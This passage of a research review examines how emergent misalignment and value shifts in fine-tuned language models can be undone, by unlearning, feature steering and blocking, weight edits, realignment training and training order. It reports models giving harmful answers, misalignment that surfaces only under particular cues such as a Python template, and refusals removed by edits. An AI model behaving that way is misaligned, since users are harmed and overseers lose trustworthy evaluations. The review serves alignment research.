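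Isolating the value change is harder when a model trains itself, because nobody designed the change and no existing dataset contains it alone. A developer could train the base model on the shifted model's answers to questions about values, but the result would only be an estimate of the change that the rounds of self-training produced.

### Moving where the skill is least sensitive

Bach and colleagues take a different approach that needs no value-only run. Their method uses 50 harmful examples, on which the model should do worse, and a sample of the fine-tuning data, on which it should do as well as before. Ordinary training would move each weight in proportion to its effect on the harmful examples. This method also estimates the curvature of the loss on the retained data, meaning how quickly performance on that data deteriorates as the weights move in each direction. The step is

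change in weights = (curvature on retained data)⁻¹ × (gradient on harmful examples)

If two weights affect the harmful examples equally, but the retained skill is ten times as sensitive to the first, the method moves the first weight one-tenth as far as the second. The full calculation is impossible for billions of weights, so the researchers approximate it and apply it only to the adapter. They repeat the step three times, and each repetition takes about seven minutes on one processor.

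The table gives their results for three models before fine-tuning on Dolly, after fine-tuning, and after the repair. Lower loss means better performance on the Dolly task.

| Model | Harmful responses | Loss on Dolly | Score on GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4% → 25.5% → 3.0% | 1.9 → 1.2 → 1.3 | 75.2 → 72.4 → 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0% → 24.7% → 1.5% | 3.6 → 1.2 → 1.4 | 76.4 → 60.2 → 75.1 |
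| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% → 21.4% → 0.0% | 2.5 → 1.1 → 1.3 | 20.1 → 19.6 → 22.1 |

The repair removed most or all of the rise in harmful responses and lost roughly a tenth of fine-tuning's gain on Dolly. Plain gradient ascent, which makes the harmful examples less probable without using curvature, left Llama-3.1's harmful response rate at 24.5% and badly damaged its answers to science questions. The repair was less effective when all the weights had been trained, reducing harmful responses from 42.0% to 10.5% in Llama-3.1 and from 52.0% to 22.5% in Llama-2.

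Bach and colleagues argue that they succeeded because fine-tuning leaves the structure of safety largely in place. A model's losses on different harmful examples before fine-tuning correlated with its losses on them afterward at 0.85 to 0.995, whereas the correlations for other material varied widely. But this correlation is a poor indicator of whether a model is safe, since it was 0.995 for the version of Llama-3.1 that gave harmful responses a quarter of the time. It is better evidence that the safe behaviour might be easy to restore than that it survived.

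The repaired model also differs from the original in ways that the main test does not detect. When the researchers began the model's answer with four words or word fragments that were not a refusal, the repaired Llama-3.1 gave a harmful answer 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the unrepaired model and 47.4% for the original. Random changes to the weights disturbed a repaired Qwen model less than models treated with the rival methods. But training does not change weights at random, so this is weak evidence about whether the repair would survive another round of training.

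### Steering internal features

Instead of changing the weights, a developer can change the model's activity while it writes. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break these numbers down into many thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. To steer a feature is to add a multiple of its direction to the residual stream:

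new activity = activity + α × feature direction

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used this to repair emergent misalignment in four open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice from the same field. They ran both copies on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their activity differed between the copies. For each model, they chose 25 to 39 top-ranked features whose descriptions seemed relevant, such as sarcasm, manipulation and refusal, and tested each at several strengths.

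Strengthening a single feature that the harmful training had suppressed often removed most of the misaligned answers. In the models trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 22.92% to 1.67% in Llama, from 20.74% to 2.50% in Qwen and from 27.50% to 1.25% in Gemma 2. Copies trained on good advice gave misaligned answers between 0% and 0.42% of the time. In Llama, the feature related to the assistant stating its role, and in Gemma 2 it related to polite expressions of uncertainty.

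Each percentage comes from 240 answers to eight questions, so 1.67% means four answers. The figures are for the most successful of many features tried, so they might be somewhat worse on new questions. Models trained on harmful security advice were harder to correct. Steering also did not reduce the number of incoherent answers, so it corrected only part of the damage. The features that caused the most misalignment when strengthened in an aligned model were not always the ones that restored alignment when weakened in a misaligned model.

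Steering a model with an added vector corrects the value change only while the vector is applied. The weights still contain the change, so anyone who runs the model without the vector gets the misaligned version. That may be acceptable for a company that serves its own model, but steering is of little use once the weights are public.

### Blocking features during training

The same features can be used earlier, to stop the shift from forming. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first let a fine-tuning run go wrong and search the result for features that can both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They then return to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning with a penalty:

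total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × (unwanted movement of the chosen features)²

A frozen copy of the original model, run on the same text, provides the normal level of each feature. The penalty applies only when a feature moves away from that level in the direction associated with misalignment, and λ sets its strength. Using BLOCK-EM therefore means returning to the original model and repeating the fine-tuning with the penalty added. The developer has to train twice but keeps most of what the training teaches.

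The main test was deliberately hard, because Llama-3.1 8B had to learn to give bad financial advice without becoming harmful on other subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 40% misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. With 20 blocked features, a moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. Blocking the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from training on other kinds of bad advice and on insecure code. Averaged over six subjects, a well-chosen penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, made 2.72% more of the answers incoherent and lowered performance on the trained task by about 4%. At similar levels of task performance, the penalty prevented more misalignment than steering the finished model.

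These results are for one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the blocked one, in case they had learned to work around the penalty, did not prevent the return. Replacing the activity at the blocked layer with the original model's activity eliminated the misalignment, so the signal was already present at that layer. A new search found other features in the same layer that could now control the behaviour, and blocking these as well kept misalignment lower. Longer training had apparently produced the misalignment through features that were not blocked, and a self-training loop that runs for many rounds would leave plenty of time for this to happen.

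*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more complete block. Broad misalignment was 0.0% when the researchers removed a small group of directions from the model's activations at every step of fine-tuning, and 27.5% when they removed the same number of random directions. Removing the chosen directions from the weight updates had no effect on misalignment, probably because changes to other weights can still produce activations along those directions. If so, a developer who wants to block a value shift should constrain the model's activations and not just its weight updates.

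### Steering written into the weights

Some forms of steering can be made permanent by changing the weights. If d is a direction of length 1 associated with a behaviour, the developer replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W − a × d × dᵀ × W

With a = 1, the edit removes all of the matrix's output along d. If d is (0, 1), a layer that would have output (5, 3) now outputs (5, 0), or (5, 1.5) with a = 0.5. Full removal can remove too much, since the layer may have output (5, 1) before fine-tuning. The edit is stored in the weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs and is included in any copy of them.

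Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether such edits survive ordinary further training. They made two edits to five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, one to suppress refusals and one to shorten answers. The refusal edit reduced the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, in which about 0.1% of the examples were refusals, raised the rate to 61%, and the edit lost 69% of its effect. Reinforcement learning on different data, with a reward model, left the rate at 7%. Because the data and settings differed, this comparison does not show that reinforcement learning preserves the edit better.

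Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, including runs where the behaviour returned almost completely. The models were refusing through some other mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not trace. An auditor who found the edit intact in the weights could therefore wrongly conclude that it still worked.

The edit that shortened answers usually lasted better, probably because few training examples conflicted with it. After supervised fine-tuning, three of the five models kept all of its effect, but one lost it entirely. How long an edit lasts seems to depend on the model and on how strongly the new data conflict with the edit.

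The behaviour that returned in this experiment was refusal, which most developers would want. Refusal was also well established before the edit, and a value shift acquired over a few rounds of self-training might return less readily. Still, a developer who removes a shift by editing the weights and then resumes self-training has reason to worry about even a few bad examples. In a round of 7,000 training pairs, 0.1% is seven pairs, and a grader left over from the shifted model could easily select that many. Glass and colleagues did not vary the proportion of opposing examples, so nobody knows how few would be enough to bring a behaviour back. They recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training, which in a self-training loop means after every round.

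## Can further training bring the earlier values back?

A developer can try to reverse a value change by training the model on examples of its earlier behaviour. This realignment requires neither an old checkpoint nor knowledge of where in the model the change lies, and it may keep the skills that the model gained along with the change. In several experiments, between ten and a few hundred examples brought a misalignment score back to normal or close to it. It is harder to establish how much of the change the examples removed rather than hid.

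### Repair with a few hundred examples

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced emergent misalignment in many ways before they tried to reverse it. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each of these sets and on secure or insecure code. Every bad dataset made the model broadly misaligned, and the correct ones did not. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

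To repair the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the researchers fine-tuned it further on correct material, four examples at a time. After 35 steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers to 44 test questions counted as misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. Thirty-five steps of four make 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. On any of these counts, the repair used at most a thirtieth as many examples as the training on insecure code.

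Good examples from a different field also reduced misalignment. Correct health advice brought it down to 0.5% in the same number of steps. But the model trained on secure code was then less likely to write insecure code than the model trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original field reverse more of the original training, while examples from elsewhere mainly stop its effects from spreading to other subjects. A developer who notices the broad harm without knowing which data caused it could therefore remove that harm but leave the model still doing what the bad data taught it.

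The model's internal activity also did not fully recover. The "toxic persona" feature weakened as misalignment fell, but after training on health advice it was still stronger than in the original GPT-4o. In a separate experiment, the same feature rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A score of zero therefore doesn't rule out some leftover change inside the model. On a wider set of tests, all the unwanted behaviours declined during training on secure code, but some took much longer than 35 steps and had not fully returned to normal after 180. The researchers caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

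Refusals can return just as quickly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studies models from two families that answered more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. Training on ten safety examples stopped all harmful answers on the test for models fine-tuned on 100 samples, and 50 examples were enough for those fine-tuned on 5,000. This mostly preserved performance on other tasks. Starting the model's answer with words such as "I'm sorry" also substantially reduced harmful answers, without further training. Since a fixed phrase cannot teach a model which requests are harmful, the paper concludes that fine-tuning had not erased the model's safety knowledge. That is plausible, but the phrase's effect is weak evidence for it, because a model whose answer starts with an apology is likely to refuse whatever the request.

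### How answer length can distort the result

*An Emergent Mirage* tests whether such a repair lasts. The researchers took 6,000 financial questions with risky answers and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each. They then trained adapters for the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, either on risky, safe, then risky answers or on safe, risky, then safe answers. As training went on, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and GPT-4o mini judged its answers.

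Training on risky advice quickly made the model misaligned, and 40 safe examples then removed most of the misalignment. In runs that trained on risky advice, then safe examples, then risky advice again, the model stayed aligned through the third phase. Taken at face value, these results would mean that realignment is fast and protects the model against later bad data.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the training with each safe answer rewritten to about the length of its risky counterpart, the protection disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the realigned model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The paper does not establish why length had this effect. Longer answers give the model more text to learn from, which could explain some of the speed, and the judge may also have preferred them.

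The correction's effect on the speed of recovery is less clear. According to the abstract, rapid realignment largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, but the results section still describes a trend of realignment with the corrected data and emphasises the lost protection more. The safest reading is that the figure of 40 examples is unreliable and the apparent protection was an artefact. The model did realign, so the experiment does not refute the claim that good examples can restore alignment.

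It also does not overturn the GPT-4o results, because the researchers did not rerun that experiment, and Wang and colleagues had not claimed that their repair would survive new bad data. But differences in answer length could have exaggerated other quick recoveries. A developer can avoid this by matching the lengths of good and bad answers before comparing how fast a model learns from each.

The researchers also looked for a change in the weights that would mark when the model switched between aligned and misaligned behaviour. Earlier work had linked the onset of emergent misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights. In these runs, such turns appeared and disappeared in every phase and did not match the changes in behaviour, so a developer could not have used them to tell when the repair was complete.

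### Which kind of training moves values

All these repairs used supervised fine-tuning. A developer might prefer to use preference optimisation. The results of Bhatia and colleagues suggest that this would often be less effective. They measured each stage of training in two ways. Drift magnitude is the size of the value shift over the stage, and drift time shows how early the shift happens:

drift time = steps until the stance is close to its peak or low point ÷ all steps in the stage

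"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of the extreme value. After training on real chat transcripts, the Llama model shifted by 0.38 towards neutral answers on immigration. The drift time was 0.09, meaning that nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of the stage.

The models' stances resembled those in the data. Of the transcripts that touched on the test topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the relevant items in the synthetic instruction set were supportive. The creators of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no particular values in mind. Given this resemblance, a modest amount of supervised training on suitable answers should realign values quickly, but a later batch of ordinary instruction data could unintentionally move them away again.

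Preference optimisation on two standard datasets, where the answers in each pair differed mostly in style, usually changed the models' stances much less. But support on climate change still rose by 0.20 with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method that trains against a reward model, and by 0.27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model.

To test the methods with a clearer signal, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model generate two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. Some runs trained the model to prefer the supporting answers, and others the opposing ones. PPO still hardly changed the Llama model's support for immigration, with drifts of 0.00 and −0.02. DPO increased support by 0.53 when the pairs favoured support, which the model already leaned towards. When the pairs favoured opposition, DPO moved the model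 only partway and did not make opposition its main position. SimPO produced a drift of 0.15 towards support.

The weak effect of PPO has a likely explanation in its objective, which is to maximise

reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The reference is normally the model as it was at the start of the stage, and the distance measures how far the two models' answer probabilities differ. If there are two kinds of answer, the best trade-off between the two terms is

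new odds = reference odds × e^(reward difference ÷ β)

Suppose a shifted model gives the old, wanted answer 10% of the time, and that answer earns 1 point more reward than the alternatives. Perfect training would raise the rate to only 23% with β = 1, but to 86% with β = 0.25. Bhatia and colleagues confirmed that a smaller β allows larger drifts with PPO.

During a repair, the term that normally keeps training stable therefore holds the model close to the values the developer wants to remove. The developer could instead use the checkpoint from before the shift as the reference. If that checkpoint gave the wanted answer 90% of the time, the optimal model in the example would give it 96% of the time, even with β = 1. However, this would also pull the model's newer skills back towards the old checkpoint, and Bhatia and colleagues did not test this approach.

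Direct preference optimisation (DPO) had a larger effect on Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published training data and checkpoints from every stage. A model's values can be ranked by giving it questions that each involve an implicit choice between two values, such as emotional support and efficiency, and counting how often it favours each one. Olmo's ranking changed most during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and during DPO, and least during the final reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning made the model more cautious about harmful requests, and DPO then partly reversed this. This fits the explanation that preference training changes values when the paired responses differ in the values they express, whether or not anyone intended them to.

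When the preferred and rejected answers in Olmo's DPO data were swapped, training moved the model's values towards caution. The change was larger and more regular than the one the original labels had produced in the other direction. Both runs used the same pairs, so the contrast between the answers cannot explain the difference. The supervised stage had already made the model cautious, and training had more effect when it reinforced an existing tendency, as it did with immigration in the Llama model. By the same logic, a developer whose model has come to favour bad answers may need more data to reverse the tendency than it took to strengthen it.

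DPO made Olmo less safe even though the preferred answer in each training pair was safer than the rejected one, apparently because the preferred answers were still less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. Before reusing an old preference dataset for realignment, a developer should therefore compare its preferred answers with the current model's own answers.

### Do trained values resist correction?

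In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) argue that some trained behaviour is hard to change even for an operator who is entitled to change it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B whether a platform should remove or allow each of 500 medical claims and 500 social media posts. They then introduced a more permissive or stricter policy, first through the system prompt alone and then by training an adapter on up to 1,500 examples of the new policy. They measured the override success rate, which is the share of conflicting cases in which the model changed its decision.

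| Model and subject | Permissive policy: prompt → adapter | Stricter policy: prompt → adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical claims | 69.4% → 33.1% | 10.2% → 45.2% |
| Llama, hate speech | 50.9% → 60.6% | 48.0% → 21.3% |
| Mistral, medical claims | 80.0% → 59.0% | 67.4% → 49.5% |
| Mistral, hate speech | 73.4% → 64.0% | 58.1% → 11.6% |

In six of the eight comparisons, training the model on the new policy worked worse than describing the policy to it. In three of those six, all on medical claims, the researchers had only 515 or 527 suitable examples. That shortage cannot explain the worse results on hate speech.

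Barreto and colleagues' way of counting conflicts probably makes the models look more resistant to change than they are. For every model and subject, the shares of items that conflict with the permissive policy and with the stricter one add up to 100%. The researchers seem to have counted everything the model had allowed as a conflict with the stricter policy, including items that the stricter policy would also allow.

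In the hate speech results, for example, Llama had allowed 127 posts before the stricter policy came in. The reported rates for the three types of post are consistent with 99 of these being posts that the dataset's annotators had marked as neither hateful nor offensive. The trained model changed its decision on 5.1% of those posts, compared with 75.0% of the hateful posts and 79.2% of the offensive ones. A policy against offensive content gives no reason to remove inoffensive posts, so most of the supposed resistance looks like correct behaviour. Training changed about four in five decisions on the posts that the policy did cover.

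The study therefore provides little evidence that a trained value will resist realignment. It also covers operators imposing a new policy on a normally trained model, rather than repairing a recent shift. Its results are still a reason to check individual cases, since an average can hide both the decisions that a repair failed to change and those that were rightly left unchanged.

### Misalignment that survives in particular contexts

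A realigned model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble the bad training data. The 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study found that standard safety training could fail to remove planted behaviour that appeared only in response to a particular cue. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found a milder form of the problem in models where nobody had planted a cue.

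Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When a system prompt told it to write its answers inside a Python template, 0.41% of its answers to the same questions were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the template. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction.

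The remaining 0.41% is only about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, each answered 100 times in each of three training runs), and those ten came mainly from two of the questions. But the pattern also appeared with a different set of harmless data and in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and a developer who tests only with ordinary questions would miss it.

Mixing good examples in with the bad ones hid much more of the misalignment. When the training data was 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of the time with the Python template. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with the template was still 22.3%. The topic of a question can also trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisoned fish dishes. None of the model's answers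 were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was on a fishing trip.

This suggests that good data repairs a model better after training on bad data has stopped than when the two are mixed. A self-training loop makes them hard to separate, because each round is likely to produce mostly acceptable answers and a few that carry the shift, like the mixed datasets in these experiments. Adding more good examples to each round might then reduce bad behavior on standard tests while the model learns to behave badly only in the kinds of conversation where the shifted answers occurred.

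It is unclear whether this happens to the same degree when a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. They hoped the explicit request would keep the bad behaviour from spreading to other questions. They then tested the model on unrelated questions with the same prompt. Its answers were misaligned 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on wrong answers from a Qwen model, and 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own. In similar experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited substantially from learning from its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not benefit.

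### Repair after genuine self-training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* reports an attempt to realign a model that self-training had made less safe. The model came from a system called Absolute Zero, in which one model alternately proposes coding problems and solves them. When the researchers reran the procedure for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually, even though the coding data contained nothing openly harmful. They then gave a finished 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model a short course of safety training. The share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

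This recovery is much weaker than those after imposed shifts, but it is a single result from a deliberately light repair. The starting model may also matter. Absolute Zero began with a base version of Qwen2.5, which had not had the usual assistant training and so may have had less in the way of safe behaviour to recover. GPT-4o and the instruction-trained Llama models had learned to refuse harmful requests before the experiments shifted their values. The tests also differed, since Wang and colleagues mostly asked harmless questions and looked for harmful answers, whereas the tests of self-trained models used harmful requests. *An Emergent Mirage* found that training on risky financial advice had little effect on scores on a benchmark of harmful requests, so a model can change on one kind of test without changing much on the other.

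A second case comes from reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers, as in self-training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that a model was still misaligned in certain contexts after later training on human preferences. The rewards in that case came from a developer's environment rather than from the model grading its own work.

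These two cases are reasons not to assume that the quick repairs of imposed shifts will carry over. Experimenters who cause a shift with insecure code know that secure code is its opposite, and they know which questions reveal the damage. After several rounds of self-training, a developer may know only that some answers have got worse, and would have to guess which examples to train on and which tests to run. The health advice experiment suggests that a wrong guess about the examples could still improve the overall score, which would help users but make the remaining fault harder to notice.

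Wang and colleagues also note that real training after pretraining is longer and broader than the brief fine-tuning run they studied. Supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers made GPT-4o about equally misaligned with or without earlier safety training. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers it produced itself, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. They suspect that a model's initial behaviour has more influence when the model writes the answers it learns from. If they are right, the amount of repair needed after supervised fine-tuning is a poor guide to the amount needed after this kind of reinforcement learning. Their repair experiment covered only a model damaged by supervised fine-tuning.

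Further training also requires a source of good examples. Dubiński and colleagues used an unmodified GPT-4.1, but in a self-training loop, the model that would normally write the examples has already shifted, and perhaps so has the one that grades them. The developer can instead have the checkpoint from before the shift answer a broad set of prompts, then train the current model on those answers. This would keep more of the newer skills than a full rollback, but both methods require that earlier checkpoint.

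## Does the order of training leave a lasting mark?

A realigned model may answer like the original, but it has gone through two more stages of training, one that shifted its values and one that restored them. Good examples could exactly cancel bad ones only if each training step had the same effect regardless of what came before it, but in practice each step changes the effect of the next.

Path dependence means that the final model depends on the order of the training steps, not only on the data and settings. Suppose a developer has 1,000 sales transcripts and 1,000 examples of cautious financial advice. One copy of a model trains on the transcripts and then the advice, and another trains on the advice and then the transcripts. If one copy ends up recommending loans more often than the other, the training is path-dependent.

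Hysteresis is a special case in which returning a setting to its old value does not return the system to its old state. Consider a heater that switches on below 18 degrees and off above 20. At 19 degrees it may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming up or cooling down. If training had hysteresis and a developer strengthened a setting, noticed some damage and turned the setting back, some of the damage would remain.

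### Why the order of two steps matters

Take a model with weights w and two datasets, A and B. The gradient gA lists how fast the loss on A rises as each weight increases, and gB does the same for B. The curvature matrices HA and HB describe how these gradients change as the weights move. With step size h, one step of plain gradient descent on A gives

w − h gA

The weights have now moved, so the gradient on B is no longer gB. It is approximately

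gB − h HB gA

A step on B therefore ends at

w(A then B) ≈ w − h gA − h gB + h² HB gA

Exchanging the letters gives the result of the opposite order:

w(B then A) ≈ w − h gA − h gB + h² HA gB

Subtracting one from the other leaves

w(A then B) − w(B then A) ≈ h² (HB gA − HA gB)

When a model trained on A and then B is compared with one trained on B and then A, the effects each dataset has by itself cancel out. The remaining difference is how much training on A first changes the effect of B, minus how much training on B first changes the effect of A.

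For example, suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. Dataset A pulls it towards 1, with loss ½(w − 1)², and B pulls it towards −1, with loss ½(w + 1)². With a learning rate of h = 0.1, one step on A then one on B leaves the weight at −0.01, and the reverse order leaves it at +0.01. The results differ by 0.02, and each is slightly closer to the target of the dataset that came last. With h = 0.01, the difference is only 0.0002.

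The effect is therefore negligible for a few small steps, or when learning from one dataset hardly changes the gradient on the other, but it accumulates when all of A comes before all of B. Moving k steps on B ahead of k steps on A takes k² swaps of neighbouring steps, and each swap adds a difference of about h². If single steps on A and B alternate, reversing their order takes only k swaps. In the example, with h = 0.01 and 100 steps on each dataset, the two orders end about 0.009 apart if the steps alternate and 0.80 apart if they come in blocks. Realignment always comes in a block after the training that caused the shift, and rounds of self-training also come in successive blocks.

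The same calculation shows why reversing a step does not quite undo it. If the second step uses the negative of A's loss, the terms in h cancel, but −h² HA gA remains. In the example with h = 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to 0.1 and then back only to 0.01.

With enough training on B, the single weight reaches −1 whatever it learned before, so the mark is not permanent. But a large model usually has many settings of its weights that fit the last dataset about equally well, and earlier training can influence which of them it reaches. Experiments are needed to determine whether this influence is noticeable.

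### Measuring the effect in language models

Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, tested the formula on four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Sweeney trained each model for one step on each of two kinds of text, such as code and news, once in each order. Given the starting model, the data and the two resulting models, the formula correctly showed which order had produced which model in 66 of 72 cases.

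The trace faded quickly. In a separate test on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, both versions were trained for up to 16 more steps on a third kind of text. In the 18 of 20 runs where the difference initially matched the prediction, a median of 27% of the difference along the predicted direction remained after four steps, 14% after eight and 7% after 16. The two versions could still have differed in other directions, which this measure does not capture.

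Most fine-tuning uses the optimiser AdamW, whose running averages spread the effect of each gradient over many later steps. In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), Sweeney shows that this generally makes the effect of order proportional to the step size h, rather than to h² as with plain gradient descent. Over a window of 16 steps, the first gradient has a weight of 0.815 in the final result and the last has 0.100, because most of the last gradient's effect is still to come. The formula for plain gradient descent is also much less predictive under AdamW, where *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) calls it only a modest predictor.

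Sweeney also measured how much the order of examples matters in ordinary fine-tuning by training a Llama model with 1 billion weights on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 random orders of each. At the highest learning rate, comparing one run of each mixture would have misidentified which had the lower average loss 43.7% of the time. The differences in loss were tiny, and averaging over independently shuffled runs can cancel out the effect of order. A developer comparing a repaired model with a control should still train each several times with different data orders, because a chance effect of order could otherwise look like residue from the earlier training.

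Larger blocks of training leave a longer-lasting trace. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned models on six datasets in turn, then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. In Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA adapters, the classifiers distinguished material from the first and last stages with about 85% accuracy. When all six datasets were mixed from the start, classifiers did no better than chance. The order of training therefore left a detectable trace in the model, though such a trace need not affect the model's values.

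### When the order affects refusals

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training order can affect a value-related behaviour. The researchers started from an early checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2-1B, taken after 49 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training. They trained copies of this checkpoint on another 500 million tokens each, from sources such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. All the copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same direct preference optimisation (DPO) on general preference data.

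After supervised fine-tuning, the web copy and the safety copy were within about a point of each other on refusals, ability and instruction following. DPO then reduced the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, used in place of DPO, produced the same pattern. Both copies learned the task equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

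To isolate the effect of order, the researchers trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how much refusal each copy lost during the later DPO, on three sets of harmful requests.

| Order before fine-tuning | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 points | 25.2 points | 34.8 points |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 points | 44.2 points | 50.7 points |

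The web and safety copies differed only in the order of their training, so this is path dependence in the strict sense. Like the bank's two models in the earlier example, they scored alike on tests but responded differently to further training.

It is doubtful how far the result applies to large models, because the effect shrank as the last block became a smaller share of training. When the 500 million tokens equaled about 1% of earlier training, the safety copy kept 9.1 points more refusal than the web copy. The advantage was 3.0 points at 0.1%, with wide variation between runs, and about 0.5 points at 0.0125%. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The experiment changed the end of pretraining, so it does not show how much a short stage of fine-tuning would matter.

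### A test of hysteresis in DPO

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) claims to have found hysteresis in DPO. The experiment varied β, which controls how the loss weighs changes from the reference model. One set of Mistral-7B models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. Another set trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Each path had five runs with different random seeds.

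Pollanen scored each model by how much more probable it made a correct answer than a wrong one, so a positive score means the model favoured the correct answer.

| Type of question | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

For logic, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value that a two-sided test of this kind can give with five pairs. The p-value therefore reflects the small sample as well as the strength of the evidence. The difference in sycophancy was not statistically significant.

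A more serious problem is that the second path had twice as much training. The paper reports no control trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01, so the lower scores could result from the longer training. The second path also didn't return β to an earlier value, since it started at 0.02. A better test would train all the models at 0.01, then train half of them for 400 more steps at 0.01 and the other half for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Any consistent difference between the halves would then be due to the temporary change in β.

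The paper's interpretation of β is also questionable. For each pair of answers, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β × d)

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and d is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. To reach β × d = 2, d must be 200 if β is 0.01 but only 100 if β is 0.02. On the standard reading, a larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its reference. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to follow the preferences. He later suggests, however, that the pull towards the reference may dominate at high β, which fits the standard reading better.

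It is hard to say which β setting applies more pressure in a run of only 200 steps. Doubling β doubles the gradient at the start, but AdamW rescales gradients and removes much of that difference. The two paths gave different scores whichever interpretation is right. However, the conclusion that too much alignment pressure does irreversible damage depends on Pollanen's interpretation being right, and it also needs the missing control.

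The experiment also mainly measured abilities. Of its 14 test questions, three were on logic and two were on sycophancy, the category closest to a value. In the main series of runs, the single model trained at β = 0.01 scored +1.25 on sycophancy, while the five models trained at the same setting in the hysteresis test averaged −0.75. With so few questions and so much variation, the test provides little evidence about whether value shifts show hysteresis.

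### Alternating misalignment and realignment

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, studied a more direct case, in which an attacker and a defender take turns fine-tuning the same model. They first compared six methods of making a model unsafe. Four used supervised fine-tuning: LoRA, its variants QLoRA and AdaLoRA, and IA3, which only rescales some of the model's internal signals. The other two were DPO and ORPO. ORPO, which uses no reference model, trains the model to imitate the preferred answer while making the rejected answer relatively less likely.

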